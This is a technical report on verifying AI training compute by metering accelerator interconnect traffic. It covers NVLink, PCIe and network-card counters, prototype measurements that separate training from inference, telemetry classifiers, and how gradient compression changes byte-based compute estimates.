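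Ansari suggests using adapted counters for domestic regulation in the near term, where cloud companies cooperate, and developing an enclosed guarantee processor for agreements that need stronger assurance. This division seems reasonable for byte counts too. An honest company could use existing counters to catch mistakes in its reports, and a regulator could ask for the readings now. The guarantee processor would be better for checking a rival state's reports. Since all traffic would pass through it, it could count bytes on every link, including the NVLink connections that taps can't reach. Nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip.

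## Traffic through PCIe and host memory, and what a complete meter must cover

An NVLink counter records only data sent over NVLink. Accelerators can also exchange data over PCIe, through the server's ordinary memory or its main processor (CPU), and some AI servers have no NVLink at all. A meter that covers only the fastest links could therefore read zero throughout a training run.

### Routes off the accelerator

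NCCL picks a route based on the hardware it detects. Two GPUs in the same server can read and write each other's memory directly, over NVLink if they have it and otherwise over PCIe. Where direct access isn't possible, the sender writes the data to host memory (the memory attached to the CPU), and the receiver reads it from there.

Data for another server has to reach a network card. According to Nvidia's guide to NCCL's settings, in servers with NVLink the card by default reads outgoing data directly from the GPU's memory. In other servers, the data goes through host memory first. Some Nvidia systems also have NVLink-C2C, a chip-to-chip link that lets a GPU and a CPU share memory and is separate from the NVLink connections between GPUs. Recent versions of NCCL use NVLink-C2C by default to reach a network card attached to the CPU.

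A GPU can also pass its data over NVLink to another GPU in the same server, which forwards it to a network card. NCCL does this by default for point-to-point messages, which pipeline and expert parallelism use.

The table shows how many gigabytes the counters would record as sent if one accelerator sent a gigabyte to another. It gives one total for all the accelerators and a separate total for all the network cards.

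| Route | NVLink | PCIe | NVLink-C2C | Network cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same server, over NVLink | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same server, over PCIe | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Same server, PCIe and host memory | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Other server, over PCIe, with or without host memory | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Other server, through the CPU over NVLink-C2C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Other server, relayed by a second accelerator | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

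Nvidia's GPUs already have counters for all three accelerator columns. The DCGM tool reports bytes sent and received over PCIe, NVLink and NVLink-C2C, measured at the GPU. The PCIe figures include packet headers and are also available as cumulative totals. For NVLink-C2C, an operator can read the data with or without headers. AMD also reports traffic over XGMI, its links between GPUs, separately from PCIe traffic. The profiling tool described in AMD's *XGMI and PCIe metrics sampling and monitoring* shows the amount of data transferred over XGMI but gives PCIe traffic as a rate.

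The GPU's PCIe counter doesn't record where the data went, so a gigabyte sent to a neighboring GPU, to host memory or to another server produces the same reading.

### Servers without NVLink

Nvidia's data sheet *RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition* (2025) describes a current server GPU with 96 gigabytes of memory and a PCIe 5.0 connection, and lists no NVLink. A server can hold eight of these, for a total of 768 gigabytes. A typical training setup uses 18 bytes per parameter, so that is enough memory for the parameters, gradients and optimizer state of a model with about 40 billion parameters, though activations would need some of the space. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model across two servers whose GPUs had only PCIe, so an NVLink meter would have recorded nothing.

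Traffic between GPUs in the same server can also go through the network cards, just as traffic between servers does. Nvidia compares two designs for eight-GPU servers without NVLink. In the older one, data moving between GPUs attached to different CPUs must cross the link between the CPUs, which limits it to 25 gigabytes per second or less. In the newer one, NCCL sends this traffic through the network cards instead, at up to 50 gigabytes per second per GPU.

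This makes estimates of model size from the scale-out ports less reliable. The method worked fairly well in the Llama configuration because tensor traffic stayed on NVLink. If eight GPUs in the newer PCIe design shared each layer, some of their tensor traffic would pass through the network cards and look like gradient traffic.

### How much slower PCIe is

In the Llama configuration with 128 replicas, each accelerator sends about 237 gigabytes of tensor traffic per step. The table shows how long this would take at each link's full one-way speed. The Rubin and Blackwell rows both assume a PCIe Gen6 connection. Nvidia puts Rubin's NVLink at over 14 times the bandwidth of PCIe Gen6. For Blackwell, the assumption is based on Nvidia's *Platform Software and Configuration*, which describes a Gen6 link between the GPU and its network card.

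| Chip | NVLink (GB/s) | PCIe (GB/s) | Time over NVLink | Time over PCIe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 450 | 64 | 0.53 s | 3.7 s |
| Blackwell | 900 | 128 | 0.26 s | 1.9 s |
| Rubin | 1,800 | 128 | 0.13 s | 1.9 s |

On H100s, the tensor exchange would take 3.2 seconds longer over PCIe. If the chips wait for it, each step would take about 9.4 seconds instead of 6.2, and a 60-day run would take about 91 days. This estimate is optimistic for PCIe, because a ring exchange runs only as fast as its slowest link. If one link ran at 25 gigabytes per second, as the link between CPUs does in the older server design, the exchange would take 9.5 seconds and the step about 15.

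A developer who has NVLink would have good reason to use it for tensor traffic. But training is still possible with a slowdown of 1.5 to 2.5 times, so low NVLink traffic can't prove that little training took place. The slowdown should be larger on the newest chips, because they would finish their arithmetic sooner and spend more of each step waiting for data. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives Rubin 3.5 times Blackwell's training speed in a four-bit number format, while the PCIe speed in the table stays the same.

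Gradient traffic can use PCIe without slowing training much. Each accelerator sends 12.6 gigabytes of gradients per step, which takes 0.2 seconds over an H100's PCIe connection, or about 3 percent of the step. The scale-out port is slower than PCIe, at 50 gigabytes per second, so PCIe doesn't slow gradients bound for other servers. In many H100 servers, these gradients already travel over PCIe, and an NVLink counter would not count them even in ordinary training.

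NVLink-C2C is much faster than PCIe. According to Tom's Hardware, the NVLink-C2C connection between Nvidia's Vera CPU and Rubin GPUs has a bandwidth of 1.8 terabytes per second, half that of Rubin's NVLink. Data for another server must still go through a network card, so the connection's speed matters mostly when GPUs exchange data with host memory or with other GPUs that share their CPU.

### What else travels over PCIe

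Including PCIe closes a large gap in coverage, but PCIe also carries data unrelated to communication between accelerators. How much this matters depends on the kind of data.

Loading training text adds negligible traffic, because a whole Llama replica takes in about 278 kilobytes of text per step, while each chip handles gigabytes of gradients. Loading the model moves more data, about 6.3 gigabytes for each of the 128 accelerators at two bytes per parameter, but it happens only when a job starts or restarts. Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that this transfer is also one-directional, unlike training traffic. A meter with separate totals for sent and received bytes would show it as a burst of received data.

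Checkpoints, the saved copies of a model's state that let a run resume after a failure, go the other way. The precise parameters and the optimizer's running averages take 12 bytes per parameter in the typical setup, or 4.9 terabytes for the Llama model. If the 16,384 accelerators each save a different part, each saves only 0.3 gigabytes. Even a checkpoint at every step would add just 2 percent to the 13.6 gigabytes that each accelerator sends to other servers.

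Memory offload could cause a much larger error. Developers who run short of accelerator memory can keep some data in host memory and fetch it when needed. If each Llama accelerator offloaded a full copy of the activations passed between its layers, it would send about 34 gigabytes to host memory in the forward pass and fetch the same amount in the backward pass. This traffic is well over twice the accelerator's gradient traffic, and a single accelerator training a model alone could also generate it.

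Excluding all traffic addressed to host memory would remove real communication along with the offload traffic. In servers without NVLink, outgoing gradients also pass through host memory by default on their way to the network card.

Inference also adds to the PCIe total. In *ConnectX-8 SuperNIC*, a presentation on Nvidia's network card, Burstein (2025) says that training has minimal contact with the outside world, while inference exchanges a lot of data with it.

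### Counting the same byte twice

Adding the PCIe and network-card counts would count much of the scale-out traffic twice. In the Llama configuration, each accelerator sends 13.6 gigabytes per step to other servers. If those bytes cross the accelerator's PCIe connection, both counters record them, for a total of 27.2 gigabytes. A verifier who treated the whole sum as gradients would estimate 872 billion parameters, more than twice the true 405 billion.

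Relayed messages cause double counting even if the network card's count is left out, because the first accelerator counts them on NVLink and the second counts them on PCIe. This would hardly matter for the Llama run, where pipeline messages make up about 1 gigabyte of the scale-out traffic. In a mixture-of-experts run that spreads its experts over many servers, it could nearly double the measured expert traffic and any compute estimate based on it.

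The right counter to read also changes between hardware generations. Burstein lists saved NVLink-C2C bandwidth among the benefits of the PCIe switch built into ConnectX-8. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA ConnectX-8 SuperNIC PCIe Gen6 800G NIC Detailed* describes two PCIe links from this card in Nvidia's GB300 system, one to the CPU and one to the GPU. Gradients can therefore go straight from the GPU to the card. In a system that routes them through the CPU, they would appear on the NVLink-C2C counter. The same training run could produce a high PCIe reading on one system and almost none on the other.

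### Metering at the package boundary

To avoid these gaps, a meter must count everything that crosses the boundary of the accelerator package, the sealed unit that contains the processor and its own fast memory. Every route in the table crosses this boundary, regardless of the software or the server's layout. This count correctly excludes traffic between the processor and the memory inside the package, which isn't communication with other chips.

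The meter's boundary must go around each accelerator rather than the whole board. Nvidia's GB200 combines one Grace CPU with two Blackwell GPUs, joined by NVLink-C2C. A meter at the edge of this unit would usefully exclude offload to the CPU's memory, but it would also miss any data the two GPUs exchanged through the CPU. Counting at each GPU includes both kinds of traffic, and the verifier can subtract the offload later if there is evidence of its size.

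The meter should keep a separate count for each link and direction, because one combined total would be a poor basis for that subtraction. With separate counts, a verifier can compare NVLink traffic with the tensor formulas and recognize model loading as mostly received data. A Rubin GPU's meter would have to count about 5.7 terabytes per second if all three kinds of link were busy in both directions and one GPU could use the full NVLink-C2C bandwidth. The guarantee processor that Ansari describes would sit at the same boundary, but a simple meter, such as a byte-counting tap, should handle this speed more easily because it would not have to inspect the data.

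The verifier can then check these totals against the network cards' counts, without adding the cards' bytes again. Suppose the Llama accelerators offload activations, and each sends 47.6 gigabytes per step over PCIe while its share of the network-card count is 13.6 gigabytes. If the CPU sent nothing of its own, the other 34 gigabytes must have stayed in the server. A network-card count higher than the accelerators' combined PCIe and NVLink-C2C count would mean that the CPU was also sending data or that an accelerator lacked a meter. The two kinds of counter include different headers, so differences of a few percent would be normal.

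Reconciliation alone can't show whether those 34 gigabytes went to host memory or to other accelerators in the same server. Comparing bytes sent with bytes received doesn't help either, because in both cases an accelerator sends and receives about equal amounts over a whole step. Several readings per step might be enough to separate the two, because offloaded activations leave in the forward pass and return in the backward pass, while accelerators in an all-reduce send and receive at the same time.

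CPU counters could provide further evidence, but their coverage is uneven. The Linux kernel documentation's *NVIDIA Tegra SoC Uncore Performance Monitoring Unit (PMU)* shows that Grace spreads this traffic over several counting units, one of which combines traffic from GPUs and PCIe devices attached to another CPU without separating the two. For a later processor, *NVIDIA Tegra410 SoC Uncore Performance Monitoring Unit (PMU)*, from the same documentation, describes PCIe counts that an operator can filter by port and by destination, including host memory, GPU memory and other PCIe devices. These counts are close to what a verifier would need, but the same processor's NVLink-C2C unit counts only requests and delays, whereas Grace's also counts bytes. CPU counters would also miss data that goes straight from a GPU to the network card in GB300, so they can supplement a meter on the accelerator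 but not replace it.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin monitored PCIe and the main Ethernet card, and say that a full monitor would also need to include every other physical network card and the management networks, which operators use to administer the servers. Nvidia's older PCIe design has five network cards for eight GPUs, so reading only one card would leave most of the server's possible routes unchecked. When several accelerators share a card, only the accelerators' own counts can show which one sent a byte.

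## Measured traffic of training and inference in controlled tests

Most of the traffic figures so far come from formulas. Few people have published byte counts for both training and inference on the same machines. The most direct test dates from July 2026, when Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a prototype to find out whether limiting traffic between servers could block training but still allow inference.

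### Four accelerators and one Ethernet link

The tests used two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two Nvidia A100 accelerators. The servers had no NVLink, so the two accelerators in each one communicated over PCIe. A single 100-gigabit Ethernet link joined the servers and could carry 12.5 gigabytes per second each way. A small program on each server read the counters for the network card and for PCIe, and a database stored a sample every 15 seconds. The graphs show averages, typically over five minutes (about 20 samples).

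The training tests were a 400-step fine-tuning run of Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, and a similar job on a mixture-of-experts model with 3.7 billion parameters. Both jobs used full sharding across all four accelerators. The inference tests used the language model Llama 2 70B, an image generator and a video generator. The language model fitted inside one server, so the Ethernet link carried little more than requests and answers.

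| Workload | Traffic between servers |
|---|---|
| Training, full sharding (both models) | 2–3 GB/s on average |
| Training with rare synchronization | Spikes of 0.15–0.20 GB/s, almost nothing in between |
| Image generation | Peaks near 700 kB/s |
| Text inference | About 10 kB/s |

Training therefore moved 200,000 to 300,000 times as much data per second as text inference. Another graph in the same paper shows training traffic of about 1 gigabyte per second, which would make the ratio 100,000. Scher and Thiergart had calculated a ratio of 1.5 million for a much larger model. For DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimated a ratio of roughly 100,000. They assumed a training step every 10 seconds and inference on 72 accelerators that each handle 10,000 tokens per second.

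Of the inference workloads, image generation came closest to training in traffic. It produced 700 kilobytes per second at half a request per second, or 1.4 megabytes per request, which is about the size of one compressed 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image. Video produced less traffic because each five-second clip took much longer to compute. Training traffic was about 3,000 times higher than image traffic by the paper's own figures, although the paper describes the difference as roughly an order of magnitude.

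Loading a model produced a large burst of traffic that exceeded the prototype's limit of 1 megabyte per second, even though the work that followed was ordinary inference. Model loads could also make up almost all of the lifetime total that a cumulative meter records for an inference server. Llama 2 70B takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and text inference at 10 kilobytes per second would need more than five months to generate that much traffic.

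Sarbakysh and Moskvin set two alerts, one for sustained traffic above 1 megabyte per second and one for more than 2 gigabytes in an hour. Together these caught all the training runs, but they chose the limits from graphs of the same workloads, so the test doesn't show how often the alerts would be wrong on new ones. An image service that sustained 700 kilobytes per second for an hour would send 2.5 gigabytes and set off the second alert.

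### The same workloads at the edge of the chip

The very large gap applies to the link between servers. A complete byte meter would have to count everything leaving the accelerator, including traffic between the two accelerators in each server. The prototype recorded PCIe traffic, but the paper reports no rates for it, so the size of the gap at the chip must be calculated from the formulas.

Llama 2 70B has 80 layers and a width of 8,192. If the software split each layer across the server's two accelerators, each would send 16 kilobytes per token in every all-reduce. With two all-reduces per layer, this comes to 2.6 megabytes per token. The paper's text-summarization test ran at half a request per second with 500-word answers, or around 300 generated tokens per second. At that rate, each accelerator would send about 0.8 gigabytes per second over PCIe, while the Ethernet link carried about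 10 kilobytes per second.

In training, the four accelerators form a ring that passes through both servers, and each sends data at the same rate. The 2–3 gigabytes per second measured on the Ethernet link is therefore roughly the total rate at which each accelerator sent data. By this estimate, the gap between training and text inference shrinks from at least 100,000-fold on the Ethernet link to about threefold when all data sent by each accelerator is counted. A busier inference server could close the gap. The test therefore supports separate counts for each link much more strongly than a single total per accelerator.

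### How well the formulas fit

The fine-tuning run allows a rare comparison between the formula for full sharding and a measurement. The parameters of Llama 3.1 8B occupy 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. Full sharding transfers that amount three times per micro-batch, and in a ring of four each accelerator sends three-quarters of each transfer, or 36 gigabytes in total. One of the two accelerators in each server sends its 36 gigabytes over the Ethernet link. At 2–3 gigabytes per second, a micro-batch would take 12 to 18 seconds.

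The formula gives about 14 terabytes sent per server over 400 steps with one micro-batch each. In a separate run with full sharding, Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured a total of more than 10 terabytes. They don't give the number of steps for that run, so the measurement only confirms that the formula is in the right range.

The average rate is a very poor indicator of a run's size. Both training jobs averaged between 2 and 3 gigabytes per second, though one model had more than twice as many parameters as the other. That is 16 to 24 percent of the link's capacity, or 1 to 1.5 gigabytes per second for each accelerator. In the Llama 3.1 405B configuration with 128 replicas, each accelerator sends about 13.6 gigabytes to other servers every 6.2 seconds, or 2.2 gigabytes per second. The two clusters differ by a factor of 4,096 in accelerators and the models by a factor of 50 in parameters, but the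 rates per accelerator are within about a factor of two of each other.

A larger model has more data to exchange, but it also takes longer over each step, and developers spread it over more chips. A low traffic rate could therefore mean a small model, a slow network or a long step. Only the number of bytes per step depends directly on the parameter count, and the prototype couldn't isolate individual steps because it sampled traffic every 15 seconds, about the length of one step in this run. The graphs therefore showed the training traffic as a flat line, although it actually came in short bursts near the link's full speed.

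The experiment also didn't include a compute estimate. Estimating it with the full-sharding formula would require the number of tokens each accelerator processed per micro-batch, which the paper doesn't report.

### A run that synchronized every 500 steps

The other training test used low-communication training, in which replicas train separately for many steps between synchronizations. Each server trained its own copy of Llama 3.1 8B for 500 inner steps, and the servers then combined their changes. Traffic between the servers fell at least a hundredfold, from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes.

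The formulas predict a larger reduction, between about 560-fold and 1,100-fold. With full sharding, each server would send 36 gigabytes per step, or 18 terabytes over 500 steps. With rare synchronization, each server would send its changes to the other only once in those 500 steps, for a total of 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter or 32 at four.

The paper does not report the length of the two runs or the number format, so the reason for the difference is unclear. If the spikes are five-minute averages, a spike of 0.15–0.20 gigabytes per second represents 45 to 60 gigabytes, more than the formula gives for one synchronization in one direction. Counting both directions at four bytes per parameter would give 64 gigabytes, close to that range. Two such synchronizations would account for the total of about 100 gigabytes, but they imply a run of 1,000 steps, in which full sharding would have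 sent far more than 10 terabytes. Most likely the two runs had different lengths, in which case the hundredfold figure understates the reduction per step.

The run's repeated two-way spikes still distinguished it clearly from inference. They were more than 200 times as high as the peaks from image generation, and the alerts flagged the run. But its total traffic was 100 gigabytes, less than the 140 gigabytes needed to load Llama 2 70B once, so a verifier with only a cumulative count could mistake this training run for a single model load.

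### Inference on larger machines

Half a request per second is a very light load. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design for limiting the traffic of inference clusters, estimates the external traffic of a rack of 72 Nvidia accelerators running at full capacity. The estimates come from an AI-generated appendix and nobody has checked them against measurements, but the arithmetic is easy to check.

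The rack would serve a model with 6 trillion parameters and take in up to 450,000 tokens per second. At four bytes of text per token, that is 1.8 megabytes per second, and a generous allowance for encryption and web protocols raises it to 5 or 6. Answers would add 1 to 2 megabytes per second in the other direction. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimated only 1.4 megabytes per second for 72 accelerators. They assumed more tokens but counted two bytes per token and no overhead.

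Either estimate would exceed the prototype's 1-megabyte alert threshold, which suited two lightly loaded servers. According to Lucid Computing, images could raise incoming traffic to between 30 and 60 megabytes per second. That is still less than 1 megabyte per second for each accelerator, under a thousandth of the rate in the Llama 405B configuration. The gap in server traffic between training and inference therefore seems likely to persist at scale where one rack handles a request from start to finish.

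Many serving systems instead process the prompt on one group of accelerators, then send the stored keys and values to another group that generates the answer. For Llama 3.1 405B, the keys and values take up about 516 kilobytes per token at two bytes per number. A prompt of 10,000 tokens is some 40 kilobytes of text but more than 5 gigabytes of keys and values. If such transfers cross the metered links, one long prompt every few seconds would produce traffic on the scale of the prototype's training runs. Sarbakysh and Moskvin left stored keys and values out of their experiments and acknowledge that production inference could generate more traffic than they measured.

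### Recognizing training from readings on the chip

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether a classifier could recognize training from nine readings that Nvidia's driver software already provides. The readings, sampled once a second, were processor and memory utilization, memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the chip's PCIe send and receive rates.

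The dataset came from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. It included 867 training runs, 352 inference runs and 185 runs of other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The software calculated 166 statistics for each window of readings, including averages, variability and repeating patterns. A random forest, a method that combines the votes of many decision trees, then classified each window as training or not.

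On 30-second windows, the classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time. It recognized 98.9 percent of the windows from training runs and wrongly flagged 3.1 percent of the others. At that rate, 10,000 accelerators doing inference in a large data center would set off about 300 false alarms in every window, so a verifier would have to look for flags that persist or that appear on many chips together. When one GPU model was left out of the classifier's training data, accuracy on that model was still at least 99.4 percent.

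Almost half of the training runs were disguised as other work. When Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier on kinds of disguise it hadn't encountered, it recognized an average of 92.2 percent of the runs across all kinds, and at least 99.6 percent of the runs on several GPUs. They say the result was better on several GPUs partly because the classifier learned to recognize the NVLink traffic of the all-gathers and reduce-scatters in fully sharded training.

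The list of readings doesn't support that explanation as it stands. It includes PCIe traffic but no NVLink counter, and elsewhere the paper names NVLink throughput as an additional signal for a future monitor. On the eight-GPU servers in the study, accelerators normally exchange parameters and gradients over NVLink, which the PCIe counters don't measure. The classifier could only have picked up indirect effects, such as possible dips in power and processor activity while the chips wait for data. Even these would be blurred, since many exchanges happen between samples. A direct test would add the NVLink counters to the nine readings and compare the results with and without them.

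Rahman and Tajdari's 98.2 percent accuracy comes from nine readings, only two of which are PCIe rates, and they report no accuracy for those two alone. The figure is therefore not evidence that a byte meter could identify training from traffic alone. Rahman and Tajdari put more weight on power, because the backward pass makes training use about three times as much energy per token as inference.

The classifier also can't estimate the size of a run, partly by design. In the version meant for deployment, the stage that separates training from inference uses only the patterns of memory, power and clock speed over time, not their absolute levels. This keeps it from depending on particular models or chips, but also removes information that might have helped to tell a large training run from a small one.

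In a side experiment, Rahman and Tajdari calculated operations per byte of memory traffic for 286 configurations that involved no training. In 101 of them, the ratio fell within the range for training. This supports taking frequent readings over relying on totals, because a single ratio can fail to distinguish training from other workloads even when a pattern over time succeeds. The bytes in this ratio move between the processor and its own memory, so the result doesn't carry over directly to interconnect traffic.

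### Later tests and prototypes

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the traffic measurements on a larger cluster. The closest later experiment, Gargiulo and Kulp's *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), measured electric current instead. They clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models it hadn't seen. A verifier can use its own probe, whereas driver readings of traffic pass through the operator's software.

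Gargiulo and Kulp found that the optimizer update, when the chip changes the model's parameters, was especially recognizable in the power signal. The update depends mainly on memory speed and draws less power than the rest of the step. A verifier might therefore be able to count training steps by counting updates in the power signal, which isn't possible from a total of gradient bytes alone. Nobody has tried this, and Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings cover one chip running models of 4 to 21 billion parameters.

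Sarbakysh and Moskvin write that Amodo, a hardware engineering company, built a prototype in 2026 that limits the bandwidth of each server tray using data processing units, which are network cards with their own processors. They call the prototype a success but give no measurements from it. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists the company's current projects, including network taps and a system that checks work by rerunning it on a rack of H200s, but not the bandwidth limiter. The prototype suggests that such a device can be built, but it adds no evidence about how much traffic real workloads produce.

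More measurements may come from Lucid Computing, which plans to build a working version of its traffic limiter, so far only a design. According to Amodo, Lucid also operates a testbed with H100 servers where a government-funded team attacks verification methods and publishes the results, including failures. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* lists network telemetry among the kinds of evidence the testbed will examine, alongside power readings and recomputation.

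### Workloads without traffic measurements

Neither main study measured traffic in a cluster of realistic size. The prototype had four accelerators, and Rahman and Tajdari used at most a single server with eight. Their workloads also left out inference for many users at once. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say they also didn't test research experiments or non-AI work such as weather simulation. Simulations often split a problem across servers that exchange data continually, so heavy traffic between servers might not mean that the work is AI.

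Adapter fine-tuning is harder to measure by byte count. The developer freezes the original model and trains a small set of added parameters; LoRA is the best-known version of this method. In plain data parallelism, replicas need to exchange gradients only for the added parameters. If there are 1 percent as many of these as original parameters, gradient traffic falls by 99 percent. The arithmetic falls by only about a third, from six operations per parameter per token to four, because the error must still be propagated back through the frozen layers. The formula C ≈ 3TB/w would then underestimate the compute by a factor of about 67. The dataset for Rahman and Tajdari's classifier includes 42 ordinary LoRA runs, but nobody has published the traffic between servers for this kind of training.

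Reinforcement learning mixes training and inference, which these tests try to separate. The model generates many answers, a scoring system rates them, and the developer uses the ratings to update the parameters. Most of the computation can be inference, with gradient exchanges only at the updates. Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that a limit on traffic between servers may not work for this kind of training. In a byte count, long stretches of generation might look like ordinary serving, and each transfer of updated parameters to the accelerators that generate answers might look like a model load. California's threshold counts this compute too, so a meter calibrated only on pretraining would miss part of the legal total.

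## Training experiments with compressed and low-precision gradients

In the formula for gradient traffic, B ≈ 2wPK, w is the number of bytes per gradient entry. It has been two or four in most of the examples so far, but developers can make it much smaller. Researchers have been shrinking gradients since at least 2014, mostly to speed up training on slow networks, and some have trained small models with less than a hundredth of the usual traffic. Because the compute estimate is C ≈ 3TB/w, a verifier who assumes the usual w would underestimate compute by the same factor by which the developer reduced traffic.

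### Three ways to shrink a gradient

Quantization uses fewer bits for each value. A one-byte number has only 256 possible values and a four-bit number has 16, so software usually divides the data into small groups and gives each its own scale factor. Otherwise, a few large values would set the scale and most of the small ones would round to zero. The scale factors add some bytes. In *FP4Quant*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four-bit values in groups as small as 64, with two scale factors per group. If each factor takes two bytes, a group of 64 needs 36 bytes instead of 32, and w is 0.56 instead of 0.5.

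Sparsification sends only the largest values. In *Deep Gradient Compression*, Lin, Han and colleagues (2017) sent the largest 0.1 percent. The receiver has to know where each value belongs, so they sent each four-byte value with a two-byte count of the zeros skipped before it. Six bytes for one entry in a thousand gives w = 0.006. Sending a thousandth of the values therefore cuts the number of bytes only 667-fold, because the position counts also take up bytes.

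Low-rank approximation replaces a layer's gradient matrix with two smaller matrices whose product approximates it. An 8,192 × 8,192 layer has 67 million gradient values. At rank 4, the two smaller matrices are 8,192 × 4 and 4 × 8,192, and together they hold 65,536 values, or 1,024 times fewer.

The table shows how each method would affect the training of a 70-billion-parameter model with plain data parallelism on 1,024 accelerators. The low-rank row assumes all layers have this shape.

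| Method | Bytes per parameter (w) | Sent per accelerator per step |
|---|---|---|
| Four-byte values | 4 | 560 GB |
| Two-byte values | 2 | 280 GB |
| 8-bit values | 1 | 140 GB |
| 4-bit values, groups of 64 | 0.56 | 79 GB |
| 1-bit values | 0.125 | 17 GB |
| Rank 4, four-byte values | 0.004 | 0.5 GB |
| Largest 0.1 percent, with positions | 0.006 | 430 GB |

The last row is so high because a ring all-reduce doesn't suit sparse gradients. *PowerSGD* (Vogels, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2019) explains that accelerators can add low-rank tables together on the way around the ring, like ordinary gradients. With sparse gradients, each accelerator usually selects different positions, so the simplest solution is an all-gather, in which every accelerator receives all the others' selections. Each selection is 0.42 gigabytes, but in a ring of n accelerators, each one sends n − 1 selections. That is 2.9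 gigabytes with 8 accelerators and 430 gigabytes with 1,024, which is more than with the uncompressed two-byte gradient.

A meter reading from such a run would depend strongly on cluster size, unlike the reading from an ordinary all-reduce. But a verifier could use this only if they knew about the sparsification, and developers with large clusters have an obvious reason to choose a better exchange method.

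### Why training still works

Most of these methods rely on error feedback. Each accelerator stores the part of the gradient that it didn't send and adds it to the next gradient. Suppose a model has three parameters, A, B and C, whose gradients are 1.0, 0.4 and 0.3 at every step, and an accelerator sends only the largest value each step. Without error feedback, it would always send A's value, so B and C would never change. With error feedback, the unsent amounts for B and C build up until they are large enough to send.

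| Step | A | B | C | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | A: 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | A: 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | B: 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 | A: 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.5 | C: 1.5 |

Over five steps, the gradients add up to 5.0 for A, 2.0 for B and 1.5 for C. The accelerator has sent 5 values instead of 15, and these total 4.0 for A, 1.2 for B and 1.5 for C. It keeps the remaining 1.0 for A and 0.8 for B in memory to send later.

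Quantization errors cancel in the same way. If an accelerator rounds a value up at one step, it subtracts the excess at the next, so the total error after any number of steps is only the rounding error from the most recent step.

Without this correction, training can move a parameter in the wrong direction even on trivial problems. Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues (2019), in *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes*, give the example of a gradient that is 4 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise. Its average is 0.25, so training should lower the parameter. If an accelerator sends only the sign, the average it sends is −0.5, which raises the parameter.

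They also proved that training with error feedback eventually converges as fast as it would without compression. The delay becomes negligible after a number of steps proportional to 1/δ², where δ is the share of the gradient's squared size that is sure to survive compression. If δ were a thousandth, that would take on the order of a million steps, more than many training runs have. The largest values normally make up a much larger share of the gradient's squared size than of its entries, so real runs should do better than this, but only experiments can show how much better.

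The proof is also for a simpler optimizer than Adam, which most language models use. Adam scales each update using a running average of the squared gradient, and squared errors don't cancel. Errors of +1 and −1 add up to zero, but their squares add up to two. In a test described in *1-bit Adam* (2021), adding ordinary error feedback to Adam made training converge much more slowly.

### Experiments from 2014 to 2023

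In *1-Bit Stochastic Gradient Descent and Application to Data-Parallel Distributed Training*, Seide, Fu and colleagues (2014) introduced error feedback for speech recognition and cut gradients to one bit per value with little or no loss of accuracy. Later work compressed gradients further or moved to harder tasks. The table gives a typical result from each of four methods.

| Source | Model | Parameters | Reduction in bytes | Quality without and with compression |
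|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | ResNet-50 (images) | 26 million | 277-fold | 75.96% and 76.15% accuracy |
| Vogels and colleagues, rank 4 | ResNet18 (images) | 11 million | 72-fold | 94.3% and 94.5% accuracy |
| *1-bit Adam* | BERT-Large (text) | 340 million | 16-fold per step, 5-fold per run | 86.1% and 85.7% on a language test |
| *ZeRO++* | GPT-style (text) | 350 million | 4-fold between servers | Loss of 2.122 and 2.166 |

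The hundredfold results come from models thousands of times smaller than today's largest, and achieving them took more than error feedback. At 99.9 percent sparsity, Lin and colleagues found that most parameters were updated only every 600 to 1,000 steps, by which time the stored gradients were out of date. They had to change how the optimizer handles momentum (its memory of recent updates), limit gradient size on each accelerator separately, and start the run with milder compression. Low-rank compression also hurts results when pushed too far. On a small language model, Vogels and colleagues matched the uncompressed result at rank 4 while sending 120 times less data, but at rank 1, with 310 times less, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose from 91 to 102.

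*1-bit Adam* avoids the problem with squared gradients by running ordinary Adam until their running average stabilizes, then fixing that average and sending one-bit values. In the main phase of BERT-Large training, ordinary Adam ran for 23,000 of 152,000 steps. Those 15 percent of steps sent about three-quarters of the phase's bytes, so a 16-fold reduction per compressed step reduced the total only about fivefold. A verifier who applied a reading from late in such a run to every step would greatly underestimate total traffic. For any run that changes its compression partway, w in the formula has to be an average over the steps.

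*ZeRO++* brought compression to fully sharded training, where *1-bit Adam* doesn't work because no accelerator holds the whole optimizer state. It uses 8-bit values to halve the traffic from gathering parameters in the forward pass, and 4-bit values to cut gradient traffic to a quarter. The rest of the reduction comes from moving the backward pass's parameter gathering onto each server's internal links, where a meter would still count the traffic.

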